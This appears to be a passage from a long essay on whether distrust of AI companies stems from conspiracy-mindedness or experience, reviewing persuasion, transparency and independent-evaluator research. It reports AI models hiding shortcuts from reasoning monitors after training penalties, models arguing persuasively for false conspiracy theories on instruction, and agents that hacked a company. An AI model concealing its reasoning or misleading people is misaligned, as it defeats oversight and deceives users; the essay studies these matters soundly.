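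Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. Seeing other groups as a threat is associated with about 31% of the variation in conspiracy belief, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.30 to 0.82). Trust is associated with only 7%, so most of the variation in conspiracy belief is unrelated to trust. This is another reason not to treat a poll about distrust of AI executives as a count of conspiracy believers.

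General personality has almost nothing to do with conspiracy belief, as the last two rows illustrate. The stronger correlations are hard to interpret. Seeing a group as a threat is close to being part of the belief that it is plotting, so we would expect the two to go together. Several of the other characteristics might describe a person's circumstances as much as their character. For example, a translator who has lost most of her work to AI may feel powerless because she has little power over what is happening to her. Similarly, *Conspiracy theory mentality, injustice and tolerance of ambiguity* reports that among 253 adults, those who thought the world unjust tended to be more conspiracy-minded, but some of them may have thought so because they had been treated unjustly.

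These correlations can't show what causes what. Experiments that try to create a need and then measure belief are better evidence about causes. *Reasons to believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2025) analysed 971 results on people's motives and found weaker links in experiments than in surveys.

### Measuring a readiness to suspect

The case for disposition relies heavily on questionnaires that measure conspiracy mentality. The five-item version by Bruder and colleagues includes the statements that government agencies closely monitor all citizens and that politicians usually hide their real motives. A person's score is the average of their ratings of the five statements. Another questionnaire, the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, includes bolder claims, such as that someone is hiding evidence of contact with aliens.

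A sensible person could agree with some of the milder statements in Bruder's questionnaire. In 2013, the year it appeared, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Anyone who read the news and then agreed more strongly that agencies monitor citizens would have scored higher on conspiracy mentality. When Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave the questionnaire to 298 American online workers, the average score was 3.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the typical respondent leaned towards agreeing. A high score may come from a suspicious temperament, knowledge of real deceptions, or both.

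If conspiracy mentality is a trait, it should stay fairly constant while beliefs about particular plots change with the news. Bale (2026) tested this in a master's thesis, *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief*, with 986 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom who answered the same questions every month for 25 months. Lasting differences between people accounted for 91% of the variation in conspiracy mentality, and changes within the same person accounted for the rest. Lasting differences accounted for 96% of the variation in 11 specific conspiracy beliefs, so these were, if anything, slightly more stable than conspiracy mentality.

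This result is weaker evidence for disposition than it may seem. Some of the theories in the survey had few believers, and a person who firmly rejects a theory every month for two years counts as perfectly stable. Stability is also weak evidence of a belief's origin, because a belief learned from a bad experience can last as long as one that came from temperament.

### Whether believers accept contradictory theories

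In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton reported what looked like strong evidence that belief in conspiracies comes from disposition. Among 137 British students, those who believed more strongly that Princess Diana had faked her own death also believed more strongly that she had been murdered. In a second study of 102 students, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound also believed more strongly that he was still alive. Both beliefs about bin Laden were associated with a general suspicion that the authorities were hiding something, and the researchers argued that this suspicion explained why the contradictory beliefs went together. Experience seemed an unlikely explanation, because it could hardly have taught anyone both that Diana was dead and that she was alive.

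But a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories. Suppose 80 out of 100 people reject both and rate each 1 out of 7. Ten others rate murder 6 and the faked death 2, and the last ten do the reverse. The 80 people who reject both theories create a correlation of about 0.29, even though nobody believes both.

Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues checked for this in *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023) by asking 7,641 people about 28 sets of contradictory theories. They again found positive correlations, but these came mostly from people who accepted the official account. Among people who rejected it, the correlations were inconsistent and, on average, negative. The later reanalysis by Miani and colleagues, which found strong believers to be incoherent, used a looser standard. Believers often seem careless about how well their suspicions fit together, but few firmly believe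 that the same person is both dead and alive.

Pollsters could easily make the same mistake with AI. They might find that people who think AI companies hide the dangers of their products also tend to think the companies exaggerate them. This correlation would not show that anyone holds both views. Even someone who did might still be consistent, for instance by thinking that companies exaggerate the risk of extinction and hide security breaches.

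### Corruption and conspiracy belief

If experience leads people to believe in conspiracies, such beliefs should be more common where officials really do make secret deals. Sinan Alper found this pattern in *There Are Higher Levels of Conspiracy Beliefs in More Corrupt Countries* (2023). In a study of 6,723 people in 36 countries, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found that conspiracy belief was higher in poorer countries and among people who thought their national economy was doing badly. They suggested that distrust might have a rational basis in such circumstances.

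Comparisons between countries are weak evidence about causes. Corrupt countries also tend to be poorer, with worse schools and less independent newspapers, and a sample of a few dozen countries is too small to separate these influences well. Causation could also run the other way if people who assume everyone is cheating tolerate more corruption.

National levels of corruption also do a poor job of explaining attitudes to AI regulation. People in Singapore and Indonesia were far more likely than Americans to trust their government to regulate AI. Yet Transparency International, which rates countries on corruption as perceived by experts and business people, ranks Singapore among the least corrupt countries and Indonesia as much more corrupt than the United States.

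### The Tuskegee study

A sudden disclosure is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because researchers can see what changed afterwards. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis, to observe the untreated disease. Its doctors let the men think they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The doctors published their findings in medical journals, so colleagues could read about the study while the men remained deceived. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press reported it to the public.

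In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated how the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study affected other Black men. They couldn't just compare Black men's health before and after 1972, because much else changed in those years. Instead, they compared the change among older Black men with the change among other groups, such as white men and Black women. Then they checked whether the difference was greater near Macon County, where people had more in common with the victims, than far away.

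Alsan and Wanamaker found that after the disclosure, older Black men who lived closer to Macon County saw doctors less often and died earlier, relative to the other groups. They estimated that the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

The estimate assumes that, without the disclosure, the health of older Black men relative to other groups would have changed in the same way near Macon County as elsewhere. This is open to question because Southern hospitals had only recently desegregated and the Southern economy was also changing. The evidence on mistrust is weaker than the evidence on deaths because it comes from a survey in the 1990s, which did not allow the economists to compare mistrust before and after 1972.

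In a survey of Baltimore residents published in 2005, Dwayne Brandon, Lydia Isaac and Thomas LaVeist found that Black residents trusted medical care less than white residents did, but that knowing about Tuskegee did not predict mistrust. Ralph Katz and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand adults in four American cities and found that Black respondents were about as willing as white ones to take part in medical research. These results suggest that a single scandal can't explain Black Americans' mistrust of medicine decades later, though they don't refute Alsan and Wanamaker, who studied older men in the years just after the disclosure. Brandon and his colleagues thought that wider history and people's own treatment by doctors were more likely causes. If so, experience would still explain the mistrust.

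In Pakistan, experience and existing suspicion seem to have combined to lower vaccination rates. In July 2011 the public learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that vaccination rates then fell most in districts where Islamist parties had the most support. The same disclosure did the most damage where people already tended to distrust the vaccinators or were more exposed to the propaganda.

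All this concerns people's behaviour towards doctors, which ordinary distrust could explain just as well as conspiratorial distrust. A man who avoids hospitals after reading about Tuskegee may think that doctors are plotting against him, or only that they don't care whether he lives.

### Whether conspiracy belief is rising

Changes over time offer another way to test the two explanations. *Belief in conspiracy theories* (van Prooijen and Douglas, 2018) describes conspiracy belief as widespread "across times, cultures, and social settings". *Have Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Increased Over Time?* (Joseph Uscinski and colleagues, 2022) found no systematic increase by any measure, although many people assume that social media has made conspiracy belief much more common. The study compared polls on 46 conspiracy theories in the United States, some of them half a century apart, and on six theories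 in six European countries. It also tracked Americans' general conspiracy thinking from 2012 to 2021. Some beliefs became more common and others less so.

Their data end before ChatGPT appeared, and polls can cover only the theories that pollsters thought to ask about. But if the general readiness to suspect plots is that steady, it can't explain a rapid change in attitudes to a particular industry. One such change is the sharp rise Gallup found between 2025 and 2026 in the share of young Americans with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly. Temperament could help explain which young people are most distrustful, but something else must have made so many more of them distrustful that year. It could have been the companies' conduct, news coverage, fear of losing work or all of these.

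### Studies of AI

Only a few studies have related conspiracy mentality to attitudes towards AI. In the survey by Stein and colleagues, people higher in conspiracy mentality had more negative attitudes to AI, with a correlation of −0.22. Conspiracy mentality explained 4% of the differences in attitude beyond what age, gender and other personality traits explained. The respondents were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about two thirds of them men. The questions were about the technology, not the companies that make it.

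*Dark Future* (Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs about AI and tested it on 788 people in Turkey, recruited mainly through social media. Scores correlated with general conspiracy belief at 0.51, a much stronger link than Stein and colleagues found. But they correlated even more strongly, at 0.65, with fear that AI will replace jobs.

Some statements in Lin's questionnaire may not describe a conspiracy. One is that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and become able to rule humans, which is a forecast that many AI safety researchers take seriously. People with postgraduate education also scored higher than people who had only finished high school, although more educated people usually believe less in conspiracies. The questionnaire probably measures worry about AI along with belief in plots, so some worried experts would score as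 conspiracy theorists.

*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a company's conduct matters. In its experiments, participants read about an invented AI system, such as a shopping assistant called ShopWise, that was described as serving the interests of either its users or its developers. They then rated their agreement with statements such as that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society. Those who had read that the system served its developers agreed more, by half to three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the descriptions must have caused the difference.

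The effect was fairly small among Americans, where the description explained 1% to 3% of the differences in belief, compared with 14% in a Chinese sample. Americans may already assume that an app serves its maker, so that telling them adds little. Average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every group, so the description made a plot seem less implausible but did not convince most people. Participants also found a plot more believable when the system could act without instructions, which suggests that a capable product can arouse suspicion even if its maker has done nothing wrong.

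Zhao and colleagues did not measure conspiracy mentality, so their experiments can't show whether suspicious people reacted more strongly than others. They also used fictional products and combined plots by people using AI and plots by AI systems themselves into one score. Comparing their 1% to 3% with the 4% that Stein and colleagues attributed to conspiracy mentality doesn't show that disposition matters more, because a stronger description, such as one of a real deception, might have had a much larger effect.

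*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, asked 11,259 people how much they trusted AI and large technology companies. It related their trust to their attitudes to AI, their confidence in using it and how well technology met their psychological needs, but not to conspiracy mentality. The paper cites earlier research in which people who distrusted corporations in general had more negative attitudes to AI. This too is a correlation, and the distrust of corporations may be justified.

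### A study that could separate the two

To find out whether conspiratorial distrust of AI developers comes mainly from disposition or from experience, researchers would need to study both in the same people. They could first give the conspiracy mentality questionnaire to a representative sample. Some weeks later, they would randomly assign each person to read a true account of a developer misleading the public (OpenAI's exit agreements could be the example), a true account of outsiders confirming a developer's claim, or something unrelated. Participants would then rate how likely it was that particular companies were secretly working together to deceive people about AI's dangers. They would also say separately whether they thought the companies were careless or greedy, so that researchers could distinguish ordinary distrust from conspiratorial distrust.

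If disposition is the main cause, people high in conspiracy mentality should suspect every company about equally, and the accounts should hardly change their minds. If experience is the main cause, suspicion should rise for the company that misled people, stay about the same for its competitors, and fall for the company whose claim outsiders confirmed. Both could also contribute, as in Pakistan, where the same disclosure had different effects in different places.

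Such a study would need about 5,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that the effect is 0.15 standard deviations larger in conspiracy-minded people than in others. About 350 people would be enough to have the same chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is similar to the effects in Zhao's experiments.

Reading one article is also a poor substitute for years of experience. Researchers could therefore survey the same people every month, as in the data Bale used, and wait for the next leak or breach. They would know how suspicious each person had been beforehand, which Alsan and Wanamaker could not know about the men in Alabama. They could then compare people whose data was exposed in a breach with similar people who had only read about it.

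## What changes the minds of people who distrust the source

A distrusted company or regulator can try to change people's minds by arguing the facts or by being open about its own faults and interests. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on subjects other than AI, and usually measure whether people become less suspicious or more trusting. This test is too lenient, because calibrated trust also requires people to become more doubtful when the source is wrong or dishonest.

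### Arguing with believers

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether facts could sway committed conspiracy believers, on whom many psychologists thought they would have little effect. Each participant, an American recruited online, described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave the evidence that had convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The researchers had given the model each person's evidence and instructed it to talk them out of the theory. A control group chatted with the same model about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

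The conversations took about eight minutes on average and lowered belief by about 20%. In two experiments, belief fell 16.8 and 12.3 points further than in the control groups. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, belief had not gone back up. Earlier techniques had achieved much less. About half the interventions in a 2023 review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, used priming, which puts people in a certain frame of mind, such as an analytical one, before their beliefs are measured. The effects of priming were mostly small.

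The original paper contained errors. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had left stray rows in their public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, which reduced the number of participants in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The corrected data still show a fall of about 20% that lasted two months, but the more detailed figures given here come from the original version. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

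A few paragraphs of counterevidence from the AI weakened most people's beliefs, which suggests that people don't hold these theories only because the theories meet a psychological need. Most of the beliefs were not reversed, however. In the first experiment, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so nearly three quarters still leaned towards their theory or were undecided. The participants were paid survey-takers, and activists who organise around a theory may be harder to persuade.

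### Which part of the conversation matters

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether the AI had succeeded because of its facts, politeness, apparent neutrality or wordiness. They changed one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 conspiracy believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
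| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants hear that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants hear that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI must persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about thirteen in the other versions. A safety claim that rests on a company's standing has much the same weakness, since it gives people a conclusion but little to reason with.

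A second experiment, with 903 believers and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether changing people's minds required a conversation. A single message answering the person's evidence lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues suggest that a human might do about as well with comparable evidence at hand. The AI's advantage may be that it can readily supply relevant facts on subjects as different as the moon landing and the Kennedy assassination.

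The first experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so politeness or neutrality may still matter somewhat. Of these versions, the warning that the AI would try to change people's minds is the closest to distrust of a source, and it made little difference. But knowing someone wants to persuade you is much milder than believing they profit from deceiving you.

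### The same method used to mislead

The method would produce calibrated trust if it moved people only towards the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI then argued for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

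In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against a theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had almost the same effects. However, very large changes were more common towards the truth. Belief moved 40 points or more for 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

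Participants gave little sign of noticing when the AI misled them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose in both groups, slightly more among people the AI had just misled, who also rated its arguments as stronger. An analysis that pools all four experiments reports slightly better ratings after honest conversations, so the size and even the direction of this difference are uncertain. Frequent users of AI changed their views less. People who trusted AI more to begin with changed theirs more, whichever side it took, so trust in this experiment made people easier to persuade but no better at judging the AI's arguments.

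The researchers then told the participants who had heard false arguments that the AI had misled them, and had a second AI correct the claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants were willing to accept a correction from one AI just after learning that another had deceived them. But the researchers vouched for the correction, and a company under suspicion would have nobody comparable to vouch for it.

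A sceptical listener's best defence is to check some of the claims. When the ordinary GPT-4o argued for a theory, 22.8% of its claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. Suppose a listener thinks the AI is equally likely to be misleading or informing them, checks five claims at random, and finds none false. If the claims are independent, this would happen 79% of the time with the informing AI and 27% with the misleading one, so the listener's confidence that the AI is informing them should rise from 50% to 74%.

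Checking works much less well against someone who misleads with true statements. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. The share of false claims fell to 5.9% when it argued for a theory and 4.0% when it argued against, so checking five claims and finding them all sound would raise the same listener's confidence only to 52%. The instruction did make GPT-4o much worse at promoting theories, partly because in about one conversation in seven it didn't argue for the theory as instructed. It raised belief by 4.6 points when told to argue for a theory and lowered it by 11.0 when told to argue against. But it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, and a company could do the same in a report in which every sentence was true.

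In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually argued for a theory when told to, and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. This shows that developers can build a model that resists such instructions. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 can tell true conspiracy theories from false ones, because hardly any of the theories tested were true. A model that argued against every conspiracy theory would have produced much the same result, and a company with something to hide would benefit greatly from such a model.

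### When the accused supplies the argument

Every model in these experiments came from an AI company. This is a small problem when the subject is the moon landing, in which OpenAI has no obvious stake. It is a bigger problem when the theory is that AI companies hide the dangers of their products, because the chatbot arguing against it is one of those products. People who believe the theory would probably not be much reassured by the chatbot, however good its facts.

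People who distrust AI do change their minds in these conversations, but less than people who trust it. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with about two more points of belief change. People one standard deviation below average in trust still moved by 10.7 points more than the control group. In the 2024 experiments, trust in institutions made a similar difference, and conspiracy believers tend to trust institutions less.

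These results are encouraging, but the statement is about the technology, not the people who sell it. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 230,000 Reddit posts and found that personal experience was the most common reason people gave for trusting or distrusting generative AI, and that posters mostly discussed how well it worked. Someone may therefore trust ChatGPT about the Kennedy assassination and still think its maker lies about safety.

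Researchers have also tested whether it matters if people know they are talking to an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief fell about as much when participants thought the AI was a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected people to be more open to a machine about COVID-19, but found the opposite. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI became 7 points less confident in their theory, while those who thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or communication student, became about 13 points less confident. The AI had the same instructions in both cases.

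Ballot and colleagues attributed much of this gap to perceived neutrality. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, and those who thought their partner was neutral changed their minds more. But neutrality was measured after the conversation, so some participants may have called the AI biased because it had failed to convince them. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health is more personal, or because people have become warier of AI. Either explanation would suggest that a chatbot would have difficulty defending its maker, especially since people would be unlikely to see it as neutral.

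No published experiment seems to have tested the method specifically on theories about AI companies, though participants chose their own theories and a few may have picked something close. *Just the Facts* quotes a message in which the AI claimed that "general mistrust of billionaires or tech is not evidence". The advice is reasonable, but OpenAI, whose models wrote all the messages in those experiments, would have an interest in giving it.

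The facts are also harder to find, because much of the evidence about whether a company is hiding test results is inside the company, while a chatbot discussing the moon landing can draw on half a century of public evidence. Without such facts, the AI would be close to the weakest version in the table. And some suspicions are correct. If someone in early 2024 had said that OpenAI was using shares to keep former staff quiet, an AI instructed to refute them would have argued against the truth. In the 2024 experiments, about 1% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but the group was so small that this is weak evidence that the method leaves true beliefs intact.

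A single written message had most of the effect, so the facts needn't come from a chatbot. A university or a known critic of the industry could write to people who suspect a cover-up and address the specific evidence they cite. Anyone who used a chatbot could publish its instructions, as Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024, so people could see whether it had been told to defend the company.

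### Openness about drawbacks

When a speaker shares only good news, suspicious listeners have reason to wonder what is missing. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of disclosing bad news on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, and others read specific information about its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it left them with less trust and stronger belief in conspiracy theories.

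These experiments are some of the best evidence that the way an institution communicates can cause conspiratorial distrust. They are also fairly good evidence that people's responses were calibrated. People who learned about real drawbacks thought less of the vaccine and more of whoever had told them, and both reactions make sense. But the experiments compared openness with vagueness and did not test deceit, so an authority that admitted a minor side effect to hide a serious one might have gained just as much trust.

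In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked. Half read a version that sounded certain, and half read one that acknowledged uncertainty. Everyone then received conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further. Doubt therefore grew more when the government had given people good reason for it, a result few of the experiments on trust have shown. A developer that calls a model safe without qualification risks the same loss of trust when outsiders find a fault.

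Balanced information seems to appeal most to people who start out unconvinced. In April 2021, John Kerr and colleagues randomly assigned 2,928 British adults to read either a persuasive message about COVID vaccines or a balanced one. The balanced style set out risks along with benefits, disclosed how good the evidence was, and corrected likely misunderstandings in advance, according to The Communication Initiative. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers overall trusted the balanced message no less than the persuasive one, and that people who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study had similar results for nuclear power, which is a closer parallel to AI because its promoters have long tried to reassure a worried public.

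Openness also fails if people can't understand what is disclosed. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID vaccines. About 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91% blamed communication they couldn't follow, and 61% felt that important information was missing. People are not always right about why they became sceptical, but that more of them blamed incomprehensible communication than missing information is a warning for AI companies whose reports are long and technical.

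Governments can't count on openness to raise trust in them. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, reports experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust. O'Neill would probably not object, because a citizen who reads a government's records and finds poor work should trust it less. The finding does mean that an AI regulator should publish its test results because people need them, not because it expects to gain their trust.

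### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Companies and evaluators often respond to suspicion by disclosing who pays whom. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In their experiment, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not have to, and people discounted their advice too little to make up for it.

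Disclosure can therefore leave people more sceptical and worse off. Suppose a mechanic with a secret commission quotes £50 too much for a repair, and the customer haggles him down by £20. After disclosing the commission, he quotes £100 too much and the customer haggles him down by £60. The customer, now more sceptical, gets three times the reduction but overpays by £40 instead of £30.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some expect people to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to compensate. Others feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

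Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires outside the laboratory. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) notes that some experiments suggest feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm, but argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI developer's conflict of interest is rarely so clear, because its staff may sincerely believe a conclusion that also suits the company. Readers then have to guess how much the interest has biased the conclusion, and the coin-jar results suggest that they will underestimate the bias.

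Deck and Tracy write in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients and have reputations to protect. Competition and reputation are much less likely to help with AI safety. A client who can check the answer soon learns whether the advice was good, but the public may not find out for years whether a safety claim was true, and people who never chose a developer can't switch to another one.

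These findings suggest that an earlier disclosure would have solved only part of the problem with FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI secretly owned. Readers who knew about the ownership would have treated OpenAI's score with more caution, but probably not enough. A set of problems that OpenAI had never seen would have protected them better, because it would have removed OpenAI's advantage instead of leaving readers to guess how large it was.

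### Admitting a mistake

People seem to forgive incompetence more easily than dishonesty. For *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed students a video of a job interview with an accountant who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the rules, and in others of breaking them on purpose. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but less when it concerned honesty. This is probably because people see one mistake as something anybody might make, but take one lie as a sign of bad character.

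This pattern is poorly calibrated, since it rewards dishonest people for denying what they did. But in a second experiment, people who later saw evidence of guilt trusted the accountant more if she had apologised than if she had denied wrongdoing. An institution therefore gains from a false denial only as long as the evidence stays hidden. When Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat in OpenAI's exit agreements, he was admitting a failure of competence and denying one of honesty. Leaked documents soon cast doubt on his claim.

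Revealing bad news first also helps. In experiments that Kipling Williams and colleagues published in 1993, mock jurors heard a damaging fact either from the side it harmed or from the opposing lawyer. The fact did less damage when the harmed side revealed it. The jurors' reaction may be sensible, because volunteering bad news shows some honesty. It could also be a weakness that lawyers exploit, since the fact is equally bad whoever mentions it.

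In October 2026, Google made an unusually unflattering disclosure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes a model produces as it works towards an answer. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which could have been mistaken for an improvement, but the training had taught it not to mention some of the shortcuts it took. The share it left unmentioned more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

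An outsider could hardly have discovered this, so Google could have kept silent at little risk. It was also a mistake of competence, which people forgive most readily after an admission. But Google presented the episode as an example of why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which also made its usual policy look wise. Someone who already suspects Google could call the disclosure a small confession meant to distract from a larger secret.

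Nobody seems to have measured how the disclosure affected public trust, and most people have probably never heard of it. A well-calibrated reader would trust Google somewhat more to report its own problems, but would have less confidence in a clean-looking record of any model's reasoning, including Google's. An experiment could test for both responses by showing some people the full account and others a version without the error, then asking separately about Google's honesty and its models' reliability. If the full account only made people feel better about everything Google does, it would be promoting Google without helping them judge its models.

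### Certificates and checking tools

Certification labels let people rely on a claim without reading the evidence. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) and found that a label raised their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, for both minor and serious decisions. The result doesn't show whether people would trust a label less if the certifier were careless or the system were bad.

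A certificate can mislead the people who rely on it if the certifier accepts dubious applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it, so visitors would have done better to treat the seal as a warning. Dubious sites had a strong reason to apply to a certifier that would accept them, while honest sites had less need of the seal.

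Tools that help people check a claim themselves may be better at making them doubt claims that deserve it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. A website for verifying the chatbot's answers made them more sceptical. That is the right reaction to false information, but a tool that made people doubt correct answers just as much would not help them judge which answers to trust.

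Liao and Sundar's participants were checking ordinary information, which a website can look up. No website can look up whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, so most people would have to rely on a certificate or an auditor's report. To test whether that reliance is calibrated, researchers could show people the same safety claim approved by different auditors, one that has failed some systems and one that has passed every system it examined. Approval from the second auditor is much weaker evidence of safety, so people with calibrated trust would give it much less weight.

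## Can outside evaluators be independent enough to be believed?

Most people will never examine a developer's evidence themselves, so they need someone with no reason to cover for the company to do it for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, and gave METR as an example. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

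Anthropic has already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who can look around inside the company might notice what it left out.

### Access, pay and the right to publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Six METR employees received workspace, company computers and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked.

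METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

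METR's right to publish grew during the autumn. For a September summary of its tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part, though Anthropic made no redactions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the six METR employees embedded at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a veto. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

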